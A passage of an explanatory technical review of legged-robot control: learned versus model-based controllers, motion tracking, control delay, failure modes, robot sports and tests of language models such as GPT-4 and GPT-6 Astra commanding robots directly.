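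*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher policy and a student policy to prepare a quadruped for camera failure. The teacher sees an exact map of the terrain, while the student sees only depth images. As the student moves, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in the same situation. The team sometimes hides the map from the teacher and corrupts the student's images, so the student also learns to walk blind. An additional small network learns to recognise bad images and blocks them. With severely corrupted images on five types of simulated terrain, the student succeeded in 95 to 100% of attempts, compared with none for a student whose teacher had never practised without the map.

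### Following recorded human movement

Motion tracking trains a policy to imitate a recording of a person, so a robot can learn movements such as dancing that a reward for walking speed can't teach. Software first converts the recording to the robot's proportions. At every step, the policy receives the recorded pose along with the robot's measurements, and the reward contains terms of the form exp(−‖q − q_ref‖²/σ²), which are largest when the joint angles q match the recorded angles q_ref. Falling carries a large penalty. Because the policy sets the joint targets, the robot can depart from the recording to keep its balance, which it couldn't do if it simply replayed the recorded joint angles. Seo and colleagues trained a G1 this way to lift a box and to perform a dance of more than two minutes on the real robot.

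A policy trained on many different motions at once tends to become cautious and fail on the hardest ones. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first training one expert policy per motion with PPO. A single larger network then learns to imitate all the experts by flow matching, which refines random numbers into joint targets in several steps. A small second network learns to correct these targets in a simulation with stricter motor limits. In simulation, the combined policy succeeded 98.5% of the time across the whole motion library, compared with 83% for a policy trained from scratch on all the motions together.

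The team then tested 24 motions on a real G1, including flips, handsprings and breakdance moves. Of 157 attempts, 91% finished without human intervention or a safety shutdown. Without the corrections, flips were unreliable and acrobatics always failed. Flips became stable once the simulator included the loss of torque at high joint speeds. Breakdancing also needed stronger randomisation, and acrobatics needed a penalty on hard braking at the knees, which can trip the motors' overcurrent protection.

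Motion tracking requires a reference that the robot can physically follow. In Bora's experiments, a hand-drawn motion for lifting one leg respected every joint limit but left the centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, a pose that no policy can hold. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the random variation, but the robot still didn't stand on one leg. Leaning the reference pose over the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 cm, and the lifted foot then stayed off the ground for the whole motion.

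### Size, speed and delay

MiNI-Q's policy has 86 inputs, two layers of 128 units and eight outputs, or about 29,000 weights, while language models commonly have billions. The robot's own 240 MHz microcontroller computes a command in 0.59 milliseconds, or 3% of the 20-millisecond control period, excluding communication with the sensors and motors. The same network can make the robot walk with its body upright or upside down and reposition its legs during a fall. In 24 of 30 drops and throws from 20 to 30 cm, the robot was walking steadily within five seconds of landing. The failures included a motor shutdown, a dislodged battery contact and a slipped belt.

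The larger *OmniXtreme* policy takes about 10 milliseconds to run on the G1's onboard computer, including the time to estimate the torso's orientation. This again fits within a 20-millisecond period, but an unexpected delay can still make a robot fall.

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested how a delay in commands affects two policies for the Unitree Go2, a quadruped. The policies differ only in that the second one's reward includes a penalty on mechanical power, the sum of |torque × joint speed| over all joints. Without the penalty, the robot learned a bounding gait with all four feet off the ground 22 to 26% of the time. With it, the robot learned a trot that always keeps at least one foot down. The researchers then delayed every command by 20 milliseconds, a delay that was absent from both policies' training. The bounding gait's velocity error rose from 0.17 to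 0.47 m/s, and in the example shown, the robot tipped over after about five seconds. The trot's error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s, and the robot kept trotting.

This test took place in simulation, but results on the real Go2 were consistent with it. On a course with platforms of 10 and 20 cm and a ramp down, the bounding policy failed all five attempts and the trotting policy completed four. The bounding gait also lands harder, so timing may not be the only cause. In simulation without the delay, the bounding policy had climbed better than the trotting policy, so an engineer could not have foreseen the problem from its score.

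A robot can cope with a much longer delay if its policy has trained with it. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured 76 milliseconds between command and movement in the motors of a $300 quadruped. They put a similar delay into the simulator and used a network with a memory of earlier steps. The resulting policy walked on the real robot in all commanded directions. It generates a stepping rhythm internally and uses the robot's motion sensor mainly to adjust it. Delaying the joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds left the rhythm intact, although this test examined only the policy's commands and not a walking robot. Such a rhythm suits a small four-legged robot, but a humanoid that has just been shoved hard has far less time to respond, as the pendulum calculation showed.

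### How learned policies fail

Robots often perform worse in conditions outside their training range. ANYmal climbed steps up to 20 cm high, the highest it had practised, in nearly every simulated attempt, but it couldn't climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees. Bora's humanoid had trained with pushes of 0.5 m/s. While walking, it fell in 3% of tests at that strength, 27% at 1 m/s and 47% at 2 m/s. An earlier version, trained with its arms fixed, fell when one arm was held out to the side, which matters for any robot meant to use its hands while standing.

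*FCTS* (2026) argues that the training terrain limits these robots more than the policy does, and its method generates new terrain from observed failures. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), however, a G1 slowed down without being commanded to, then crossed a 55 cm gap and descended a 60 cm drop, both outside its training range. Policies can also fail on familiar terrain. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) reports that in simulated tests on terrain within the trained range, walking succeeded in at least 97% of trials, but running up the tallest steps succeeded in only 30%.

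Policies also exploit gaps in the reward. Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. The usual reward for matching the commanded speed is still 85% of its maximum at a drift of 0.2 m/s, and stepping slightly forward is easier than balancing on the spot. A penalty proportional to the drift reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. When Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist, the robot always walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit. This policy had a higher total reward and fell less often than the corrected one, so the problem wasn't visible in the logged figures. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes similar repairs to a quadruped's reward, including a large penalty added after the policy drove joints to their limits and another to stop the calves from scraping the ground.

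A policy can exploit errors in the simulator in the same way. When Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities, their policy still made progress over rough terrain, but it broke the worst-affected limit in 53% of time steps, with movements that would be unsafe on the real robot. They then reduced the expected future reward whenever the policy exceeded a limit, with larger reductions for larger violations. The rate for the worst-affected limit fell to 0.5%.

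## Learned and hand-programmed motion compared

A fair comparison of learned and hand-programmed control requires testing both on the same robot, because otherwise a stronger motor or a lighter leg might explain the result. In such tests since 2019, the learned controller has usually followed commands more closely and withstood harder pushes. These results warrant some caution because most of the researchers were testing their own new learned controller against an older design.

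### The ANYmal experiments

An early comparison used ANYmal, the four-legged robot from the previous section. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in simulation and compared it on the real robot with the best model-based controller ANYmal had at the time. Both controllers followed the same random commands for 30 seconds, with a new command every two seconds. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) later tested the robot in a forest with a policy that used no camera. They also measured the mechanical cost of transport, the work the motors do divided by the robot's weight and the distance it covers.

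| Measurement on ANYmal | Model-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed (Hwangbo and colleagues) | 0.231 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
| Average error in turning rate | 0.278 rad/s | 0.174 rad/s |
| Average torque | 11.7 Nm | 8.2 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 97 W | 78 W |
| Speed on moss (Lee and colleagues) | 0.20 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Speed in mud | 0.20 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Cost of transport on moss | 0.63 | 0.42 |
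| Cost of transport in mud | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Part of the saving in effort comes from posture. The learned policy walks with its knees 10 to 15 degrees straighter, and the model-based controller would fall far more often if it did the same. Gait also matters. In the 2019 test, the model-based controller used a flying trot, the only one of its gaits that could reliably reach 1 m/s. Its most efficient walking gait needed about the same power as the learned policy but more torque.

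The forest figures make the model-based controller look better than it was, because they cover only the stretches it managed to walk. When it fell, a person set the robot upright, and it has no figure for thick vegetation. The learned policy never failed there, although its simulated training had included only rigid ground. Indoors, Lee and colleagues strapped a 10 kg load to the robot, equal to 23% of its total weight. The training had not included this load either, but the learned policy could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the model-based controller could not climb any. A team in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest, then replaced its model-based controller with the learned one. Two robots used it to complete four one-hour missions without any walking failures.

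### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) tested three controllers on the same simulated Unitree Go2, with the same physics, motor limits and sensor noise. While the robot trotted over flat ground, the simulator abruptly changed its velocity by 0.5 to 5 m/s in one of six directions, including up and down. The robot counted as surviving if it did not tip over or touch the ground with its body in the next 5.5 seconds.

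Averaged over all 60 combinations of direction and strength, the model-based controller survived 50.4% of the pushes, and the learned policy, which followed the method of Rudin and colleagues, survived 54.0%. Neither had a clear lead, because the learned policy's results had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across three training runs from different random starting points, which is more than the gap between the two methods. The third controller, which combines both methods, survived 77.3%. The test suited it because its training included pushes of up to 3 m/s in the same six directions, and Banuş and colleagues point out that engineers could also train a purely learned policy for this test.

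Schperberg, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *MOBIUS*, found a wider gap on a 10 kg robot that can walk on two legs or crawl on all four limbs. Its forearms are 55% heavier than its lower body, and its designers could not describe its dynamics well in equations. When the robot stood on two legs, a push of about 0.05 m/s made the model-based controller fail, whereas the learned policy coped with 0.25 m/s. On the physical robot, the learned policy also followed most walking commands more closely, although it was slightly worse at forward speed. The two methods performed more similarly when the robot crawled, which is more stable. Learning seems to help most when balance is difficult and the equations fit the robot poorly.

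Like *MOBIUS*, *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) reports a large gap. Its simulated six-legged robot withstood velocity changes of up to 0.80 m/s with a learned policy and 0.11 m/s with model predictive control (MPC). But such numbers depend on how good the chosen MPC is. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) shows that a standard MPC algorithm, with a widely used simulator as its model, can make a quadruped walk on two legs and control a full-sized humanoid in real time.

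Learned controllers can also fail more abruptly. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compares a learned controller with model predictive control (MPC) on a simulated shape-changing flying robot that has to land while a force pushes it sideways. The learned controller recovered fully from pushes far stronger than any in its training, but above a certain force it missed the target or hit the ground too hard. MPC performed more uniformly across the range of forces, often reaching the target but also often landing too hard.

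### Differences that are harder to measure

The walking experiments measure precision by how closely the body follows a commanded speed. They don't test whether a hand returns to exactly the same point every time, as a factory arm does.

The evidence on the range of skills consists mostly of demonstrations. Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal to get up after a fall, which to their knowledge no quadruped of comparable size and complexity had done before. A later policy for ANYmal learned to lift a trapped foot over a step, even when the obstacle hit the middle of the robot's shin. A state machine that waits for contact at the foot would miss such a collision. These results show that training can produce such skills, but they don't prove that programmers could not have written controllers for the same movements.

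The claim that learning saves engineering work rests largely on researchers' own descriptions. Hwangbo and colleagues write that skilled engineers spend months developing and tuning a conventional controller for each new robot or even each new manoeuvre, while their own training runs took at most eleven hours on a personal computer. That figure excludes the time people spent modelling the motors and adjusting the reward, so a fair comparison would have to record both teams' working hours. The saving in computing on the robot, however, was measured. The trained network needs 25 microseconds per command, about 0.1% of ANYmal's onboard computing capacity.

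Learning can also replace some of the hand-tuning of a model-based controller. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) used recorded movement to adjust the parameters of a humanoid's model predictive controller. In simulation, the robot walked better and coped better with disturbances than it did with hand-tuned parameters.

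Engineers can check more of a hand-written controller than of a learned one before the robot moves. *MOBIUS* uses a hand-written controller for its arms during pull-ups, when they carry its full weight. Its designers simulated many combinations of position, speed, force and command, and stored those that never led the arm past its limits. During a pull-up, the software checks whether the current combination is in this set. If it isn't, the software changes the command to the nearest stored one. In a test, the hand stayed within its position and speed limits with this safeguard and exceeded them without it.

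The safeguard is only as reliable as the simulation it uses. Staying within limits at each moment also doesn't guarantee a good outcome over time. The model-based layer in the Go2 experiment respects its friction and contact constraints at every update, but Banuş and colleagues note that this does not guarantee stability. Engineers depend even more on testing with a learned policy, which can pass every test up to a certain force and fail just above it, as the flying robot's did. None of these experiments measures how many accidents advance checks would prevent on a working robot.

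### Controllers that combine both

The combined controller for the Go2 starts with a model-based trot that works without any learning. A hand-written rule predicts where the hip will be when the foot lands, and then moves the foothold to correct the robot's speed. If the robot isn't turning, the correction in each direction is

½·v·T_s + k·(v − v*)

where v is the actual speed, v* the commanded speed, T_s the time the foot will spend on the ground, and k a constant of 0.03 seconds. At the normal stepping rate, T_s is 0.2 seconds. If a shove sends the robot sideways at 2 m/s, the rule places the foot 26 cm further to that side. The programmers capped the correction at 30 cm, so the rule stops responding to any additional speed above about 2.3 m/s. The learned policy can then shift the foothold by up to another 50 cm.

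The policy also adjusts the stepping rate, the height and speed of the body, and the desired forces at the feet, 100 times a second. A model-based whole-body controller converts all of these adjustments into joint commands 500 times a second. To find out which adjustments mattered, the team retrained the policy five times, leaving out a different one each time. Without learned foothold shifts, survival fell from 77.4% to 66.6%, while no other omission lowered it by more than 2.4 percentage points. The shifts helped most with sideways pushes and made recovery from downward ones slightly worse. The controller has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

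In other designs, a programmed planner directs a learned policy. The planner can choose safe footholds, for example, while a learned tracking policy works out how to reach them without falling. The planner can explicitly rule out a ledge or a hole, but the policy needs training on similar footholds. The planner for *MOBIUS* works at a coarser level. It uses a map to calculate a route and choose whether the robot should walk, crawl or roll along each part, while learned policies control the walking. Planning 20 seconds of movement takes 10 to 11 seconds, so the planner has to finish before the robot sets off.

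The programmed part can also be used only during training. Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, trained a policy to imitate movements that a model-based controller had calculated. Unlike recordings of people, these movements already fit the robot's physics and include torques. The policy walked over varied outdoor terrain on the Mini-Cheetah, a small quadruped, and was less sensitive to errors in the model than model-based controllers were.

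### What is behind public performances

Stage shows and robot sports also mix programming and learning, and spectators can rarely tell which they are seeing. In 2026, eight Unitree robots danced in the finale of the television show *America's Got Talent*. *As humanoid robots grow more capable, what sets human performers apart?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes the G1 kneeling, rolling and doing front flips, and names a human choreographer, Fang Zhenghua. *Unitree robots dazzle America's Got Talent with martial arts* (People's Daily Online, 2026) covers another performance on the show, on 8 September, with movements inspired by martial arts. The choreography was human, but the robots probably kept their balance with a learned tracking policy, as the G1 did when it performed flips in the *OmniXtreme* experiments. An audience can't see whether an operator starts each routine or stands ready to stop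 it.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November 2026 that the company had achieved fully autonomous robot fighting only in the previous one or two months (Global Times, *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before*, 2026). People presumably made some of the decisions in earlier fights. In the new system, a learned model uses camera images to choose among about a dozen to 20 actions. Wang also said that the fights had become less entertaining because the robots now stay upright after heavy blows.

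Races need no choreography, but they test the motors and legs as much as the controller. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). *Autonomous athletes* (2026) reports that all five finalists beat Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. In April, a robot from the company Honor had won a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that it ran in autonomous navigation mode, so nobody was steering it. A robot can steer itself with either a learned or a model-based controller moving its legs, so this doesn't show which kind it used.

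The division is clearest in the tug-of-war at the same games. China Daily's *Robots rapidly adapt to real-world tasks* (2026) reports that the robots competed autonomously, two on each side. An engineer from Yobotics, which won the lightweight title, said its robots had learned their posture by imitating people and adjusted it to their opponents' strength. The team had programmed the hands to grip as hard as possible, with one palm up and the other down so the rope would slip less.

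Soccer requires a robot to balance, control a ball and respond to an opponent at once. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (23 September 2026) describes how the company's S1 model learned the game in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself. The only reward was for scoring. During 140 years of simulated play, it learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall. Skild then transferred the policy to a physical humanoid, a Unitree G1.

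S1 had some human guidance before the self-play. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) explains that it first practised kicking and dribbling, with a separate reward and a human example for each drill. The model outputs joint angles 50 times a second. Nobody choreographed the matches, and Skild attributes the play to the policy, not to an operator. The company's announcement gives no scores or fall rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the robot plays.

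The 140 years are the combined experience of simulated robots. Humanoids Daily notes that Skild did not disclose the actual training time or the amount of computing. Rudin and colleagues' simulator would take about three weeks to simulate 140 years on one graphics processor at its reported rate, although two players and a ball are harder to simulate than one walking robot.

### Goldberg's data gap

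Few researchers dispute that simulation can teach a robot to walk, but the roboticist Ken Goldberg doubts that it can soon teach one to use its hands. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the matching motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of data.

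Goldberg considers several ways to fill the gap. Human operators can guide robots through tasks by remote control, but this is slow. Many internet videos show people handling objects, but software can't yet recover the precise movements of fingers and objects from flat images. Simulation works for walking and even backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

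Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now, using conventional engineering wherever learning isn't reliable enough, and collecting data from them. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, so the plan requires far more robots. The target is also uncertain, since nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with those who expect this soon, such as Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The Robot Report names both among those who believe capable humanoids will arrive within a few years.

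Skild AI had drawn a different conclusion from the same shortage of robot data a month earlier. Its *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) argues that a general robot model needs trillions of examples, far more than real robots can supply in the near future. The company therefore trains first on simulation and internet video, and uses real-world data only to adapt the model to particular jobs. Like Goldberg, Skild has a commercial interest in its conclusion.

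Roboticists debated the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without models, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Her description fits the flying robot above. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a former supporter of modular methods, argues for relying on data because it has become much cheaper to collect. A complete four-armed kit for recording demonstrations now costs about as much as a single research arm once did.

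Goldberg already accepts that simulation works for legs, so the soccer result does not settle this dispute. Self-play in simulation would challenge his view if it produced robots that could reliably handle fragile or slippery objects. Skild says it is extending the method to everyday tasks, but has so far reported results only for soccer.

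## Language models commanding balance and walking directly

In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to make a robot walk with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that had no special training for robots. They gave the model direct control of a simulated A1, a four-legged Unitree robot with 12 motorised joints.

### GPT-4 and the quadruped

GPT-4 received the robot's state as text ten times per simulated second and replied each time with twelve whole numbers. Software converted these into target angles for a PD controller running at 200 Hz. GPT-4 took far longer than a tenth of a second to reply, so the simulator paused after each command until the next one arrived.

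The prompt, the text the model receives, consists of a description and a history. The description states the task and the control rate, explains what each number means, lists the joints in order and outlines how the PD controller uses the model's answer. The history contains the last 50 observations and commands, which cover five seconds of movement, or several steps.

A robot that has not yet moved has no history to give GPT-4, so Wang and colleagues trained a walking policy by reinforcement learning, following the method of Rudin and colleagues, and used recordings of it walking as the initial history. GPT-4 continued from these examples, and its own commands gradually replaced them. After five seconds the history contained only movement that GPT-4 had produced, but the gait had started with a controller that could already walk.

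With this prompt, the A1 walked on flat and uneven ground and once recovered after nearly falling. GPT-4 also made ANYmal walk on flat ground in a different simulator, again with examples from a trained policy. The A1's gait was clearly worse than that of learned policies running at 50 Hz. Five other language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, could not make the robot walk.

The team then removed or changed parts of the prompt, usually running five ten-second trials of each version. Without the description, the robot had almost no chance of walking. Shorter histories also made its walking worse. When the history contained only past commands, the robot failed to walk, so GPT-4 needed sensor feedback and could not just repeat a rhythm.

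The format of the numbers mattered as much as their content. In 20-second trials, the robot stayed up for an average of 14% of the time when the prompt contained ordinary decimals, and it never lasted the full trial. When the values were rescaled to positive whole numbers, it stayed up for 72% of the time and completed 60% of the trials. GPT-4 processes text in pieces called tokens, and a small whole number is one token while a decimal takes several. The extra tokens apparently make it harder for the model to relate one value to another, a problem that controllers written in code don't have.

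Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4 did more than copy its examples. Given the same observations, the reinforcement-learning policy would have produced noticeably different, less regular joint targets. But a model that continues a rhythm and corrects it slightly would also produce a regular pattern, so this evidence doesn't establish how much GPT-4 inferred about walking. Small changes in the prompt's wording could alter the gait dramatically. All the tests were in simulation, and they cost about $2,000 in GPT-4 fees.

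### Learning to balance a pole

Two years later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2025) used no examples from an existing controller in *LLMs for Sensory-Motor Control*. Their main task was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart carries a pole on a free hinge and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The pole falls much like the pendulum used to model a robot's body.

The language model describes a strategy in words, turns it into if-then rules, and then writes the rules as a Python program. After each run, the model receives the score and the last 20 steps of sensor readings and commands, and revises the program, up to 100 times. The task description leaves out the length of the pole and the strength of the push, so the model has to infer their effects from the results. The researchers also relabelled the commands, and in one version rescaled the sensor readings,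 so that a memorised solution would not work.

In one run, the first program written by Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, scored about 50 out of 500. It had sensible rules for the cart's position and speed, but the rules were ordered so that only those about the pole's angle ever took effect. The next versions scored 116 and 297, and the fourth iteration reached 500. The successful program used both the pole's angle and how fast it was changing, and gave priority to the rate of change. The capture point also combines position and speed, because a pole that leans slightly but is falling fast needs a stronger response than one that leans further and is coming back up.

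The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reached the maximum score in all ten runs of both versions of the task. On a harder version with continuous forces and a maximum score of 1,000, its best programs averaged 739 and Qwen2.5's averaged 830. Qwen2.5 did badly at swinging up a hanging pendulum. An attempt at that task doesn't end when the controller fails, so the last 20 steps often didn't contain the mistake.

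These results show that a language model can work out a rule for balance from a description and some feedback. However, the finished program issues each push, so the model never has to respond while the pole is falling. CartPole also involves only four sensor readings and a choice between left and right, whereas a humanoid has 29 joints and loses its footing if they move in the wrong combination.

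### Standing up and staying up

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July, tested direct control on simulated bodies that were increasingly difficult to control. It covered several of Anthropic's Claude models as well as models from OpenAI, Google and others. Under direct control, the models chose forces or torques at each step while the simulator was paused.

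On a simple pendulum, newer Claude models mostly began no better than older ones, but they improved more over repeated attempts because they changed their approach after a failure. All models did poorly on an unfamiliar game that required keeping a ball in the air with two flippers.

The harder tests used Unitree's G1 humanoid and its Go2, a quadruped with 12 joints. Each robot had to either stay upright or stand up after starting collapsed on the floor. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced by commanding its motors but could not make it stand up. The balancing runs lasted only about two seconds, and few models balanced a robot reliably on their first attempt.

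Balancing for two seconds is a weak test for a quadruped, whose four feet span a large area, but a demanding one for a humanoid. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, Claude models got better at keeping the G1 humanoid upright, but the results remained weak. No model got the G1 up from the floor, whether by commanding it directly, writing a controller in Python, or training a policy for up to four hours, so this failure is little evidence of a problem specific to direct control.

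Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a demonstration that went further, in which a user of the social network X had GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI released in 2026, send joint targets to a simulated Go1, another Unitree quadruped. The user ran the model at 50 Hz, like a reinforcement-learning policy, but paused the physics between calls. Over 250 calls, the robot walked for about five seconds. This is a second-hand account of a single demonstration, and it doesn't report the distance walked or the number of failed attempts. Still, it suggests that a language model can produce a walking gait for a small quadruped at the rate of a normal policy if the simulator pauses between calls.

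### GPT-6 Astra and the humanoid

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026), from the robotics company Galbot, reports the most detailed test of a humanoid. The team asked Astra to walk a simulated G1 across a cluttered course to a goal about 9 m away. The PASSAGE system normally does this with two learned parts. A planner generates whole-body motion half a second ahead, and a tracking policy, ScaleTrack, moves the joints to follow it. The team replaced the planner with Astra and left the tracker unchanged.

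In strict terms this is hybrid control, because a learned policy sends the joint commands and can correct small errors of balance. But the tracker doesn't decide how to walk. Astra had to compose the motion itself as 25 frames, one for every fiftieth of a second. Each frame contains 65 numbers:

- the height of the body (1 number)
- the direction of gravity relative to the body (3)
- its horizontal velocity (2)
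- its turning rate (1)
- the angle and speed of all 29 joints (58)

Every call therefore required 1,625 values that had to agree with each other. If the body moves forwards at 0.5 m/s, for example, a foot that stays on the floor has to move 25 cm backwards relative to the hips in half a second. The hip, knee and ankle angles in all 25 frames have to produce that movement, or the foot will slide. The joint speeds also have to match the changes in angle, so if a knee bends by 0.02 radians between two frames, the speed given for it has to be 1 radian per second. A motion can be physically impossible even if every joint stays within its limits.

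Astra and PASSAGE started in the same position and received the same goal, terrain heights and suggested route. To reach the goal, the robot had to stop within half a metre of it. An attempt ended early if the robot fell or moved less than 10 cm in eight seconds. Astra made its first attempt without experience of the course. Before each later attempt, it received written notes on its progress, falls and collisions, and before the fifth it also received a recording of walking on another course.

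| Planner | Outcome | Simulated time | Progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASSAGE | Reached the goal | 13.18 s | 8.62 m |
| Astra, attempt 1 | Fell | 9.80 s | 1.56 m |
| Astra, attempt 2 | Stopped making progress | 20.28 s | −0.02 m |
| Astra, attempt 3 | Stopped making progress | 8.00 s | 0.01 m |
| Astra, attempt 4 | Stopped making progress | 8.48 s | 0.16 m |
| Astra, attempt 5 | Upright when time ran out | 30.00 s | 2.60 m |

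The robot fell in the first attempt, then stayed upright but hardly moved in the next three. In the fifth it travelled 3.8 m, partly in the wrong direction, and ended 6.5 m from the goal. Its average progress was 9 cm per second, compared with 65 cm per second for PASSAGE. Astra failed at walking and never got the robot to the main group of obstacles, so the course did not test whether it could avoid them.

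The result comes from one course and one sequence of attempts, each building on the last, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. Before the fifth attempt, the team changed the walking clip and the gait's timing and size together, so it is impossible to tell which change helped. The comparison favours PASSAGE, because engineers had trained its planner to produce this kind of motion. Several members of the Galbot team had also helped develop PASSAGE.

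Some of the difficulty may come from the format, which requires 58 joint values fifty times a second. A language model might do better with fewer numbers. The Galbot team tested two shorter formats, using simple hand-written motion generators instead of Astra. One format specified only the pelvis, wrists and ankles, and the other specified 14 body parts. In 12 runs with each format, the robot reached the end point and stayed there four times with the shorter one and three times with the longer one. No run met the stricter standard, which also required the robot to avoid hard contact with obstacles. Fewer numbers therefore do not make the problem easy, although these runs can't show how Astra would have used either format.

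The language model can give much shorter commands if a lower-level policy is already trained to walk. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), the language model outputs just three numbers, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a trained policy produces the 14 joint targets, so the language model no longer composes a gait.

### How late an answer can be

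In Galbot's fifth attempt, Astra took an average of 39.86 seconds to answer each of 250 calls. The calls took 9,965 seconds (about 2.8 hours) in total for 30 seconds of motion, 332 times slower than real time. By comparison, PASSAGE plans in about 0.08 seconds.

Other models are faster but still far too slow. Berman and colleagues say real-time control of their legged robots requires roughly 83 Hz, or one command every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands per second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn.

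The pendulum example shows what such a delay means for a robot that is trying to balance. If the capture point starts just 1 mm from the centre of pressure and nothing corrects it, the factor e^(t/T), with T still about 0.3 seconds, gives these errors:

| Delay | Example | Error after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | One cycle of a 50 Hz policy | 1.07 mm |
| 0.1 s | One cycle at GPT-4's nominal rate | 1.4 mm |
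| 0.5 s | One motion proposal in Galbot's test | 5 mm |
| 2.5 s | One command at 0.4 Hz | 3.8 m |

The last figure only means that the robot would already be on the floor. With a sole that extends 10 cm in the direction of the fall, even this almost perfectly balanced robot would have to step after about 1.4 seconds. Stiff ankles would give a standing robot more time, but they can't make it walk. A robot that had to wait 40 seconds for each command would fall long before the first one arrived.

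A fast controller underneath relaxes this requirement. PASSAGE's planner takes 0.08 seconds, longer than one cycle of a 50 Hz policy, but this is acceptable because the tracker keeps working in the meantime. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a separate locomotion controller likewise handles a real humanoid's fast movements while Astra directs what the robot does with its hands. Delay still causes trouble even when another controller keeps the robot upright. The same paper describes a prototype test in which simulated time keeps running while Astra reasons, so its observations can be out of date before it acts on them.

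### What faster models would change

These delays can't explain why the robot fell in the first attempt or made so little progress in the others. Galbot paused the physics during every call, so the robot did not tip any further while Astra was calculating, and each answer took effect in the same physical state that Astra had observed. The simulator also paused for the Claude models that could not make the Go2 stand up, so delay can't explain their failure either.

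To make a robot walk, a language model therefore has to compose a physically coherent motion and do so before the robot falls. Faster models would solve only the timing problem. If Astra had given the same answers 332 times faster, the fifth attempt would have run in real time, but the robot would still have ended up 6.5 m from the goal.

Whether speed or composing the motion is the larger obstacle depends on the robot's body. For the simulated quadrupeds that GPT-4 and Astra walked, speed seems to be the larger problem, since both models produced usable joint targets when the simulator waited for them. A quadruped needs 12 targets at a time and can walk even when they are clumsy. For the humanoid, composing the motion was already too hard, even with a learned tracker correcting the balance.

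Greater speed could still help indirectly by allowing more practice. Thirty seconds of motion took almost three hours to produce, and the Galbot team's computing budget allowed only five attempts. Faster or cheaper models could make hundreds, though it is uncertain whether they would learn from them. Newer Claude models improved on the pendulum when they could try again, but Astra's second, third and fourth attempts at walking covered less ground than its first.

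More reasoning per command makes the delay even longer, and in locomotion tests by Berman and colleagues it clearly helped only OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers suspect that it interfered with quick reactions in most of the other models.

Engineers can also avoid the time limit by running the model in advance, as Carvalho and Nolfi did. *MimicAgent* (2026) applies this approach to walking robots, using language models to write reference motions for a quadruped, which a policy then learns to imitate. The model's task is easier because it has no time limit and training can correct some of the physical errors in its motions, but the policy does the balancing.

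## Language models commanding arms and grippers directly

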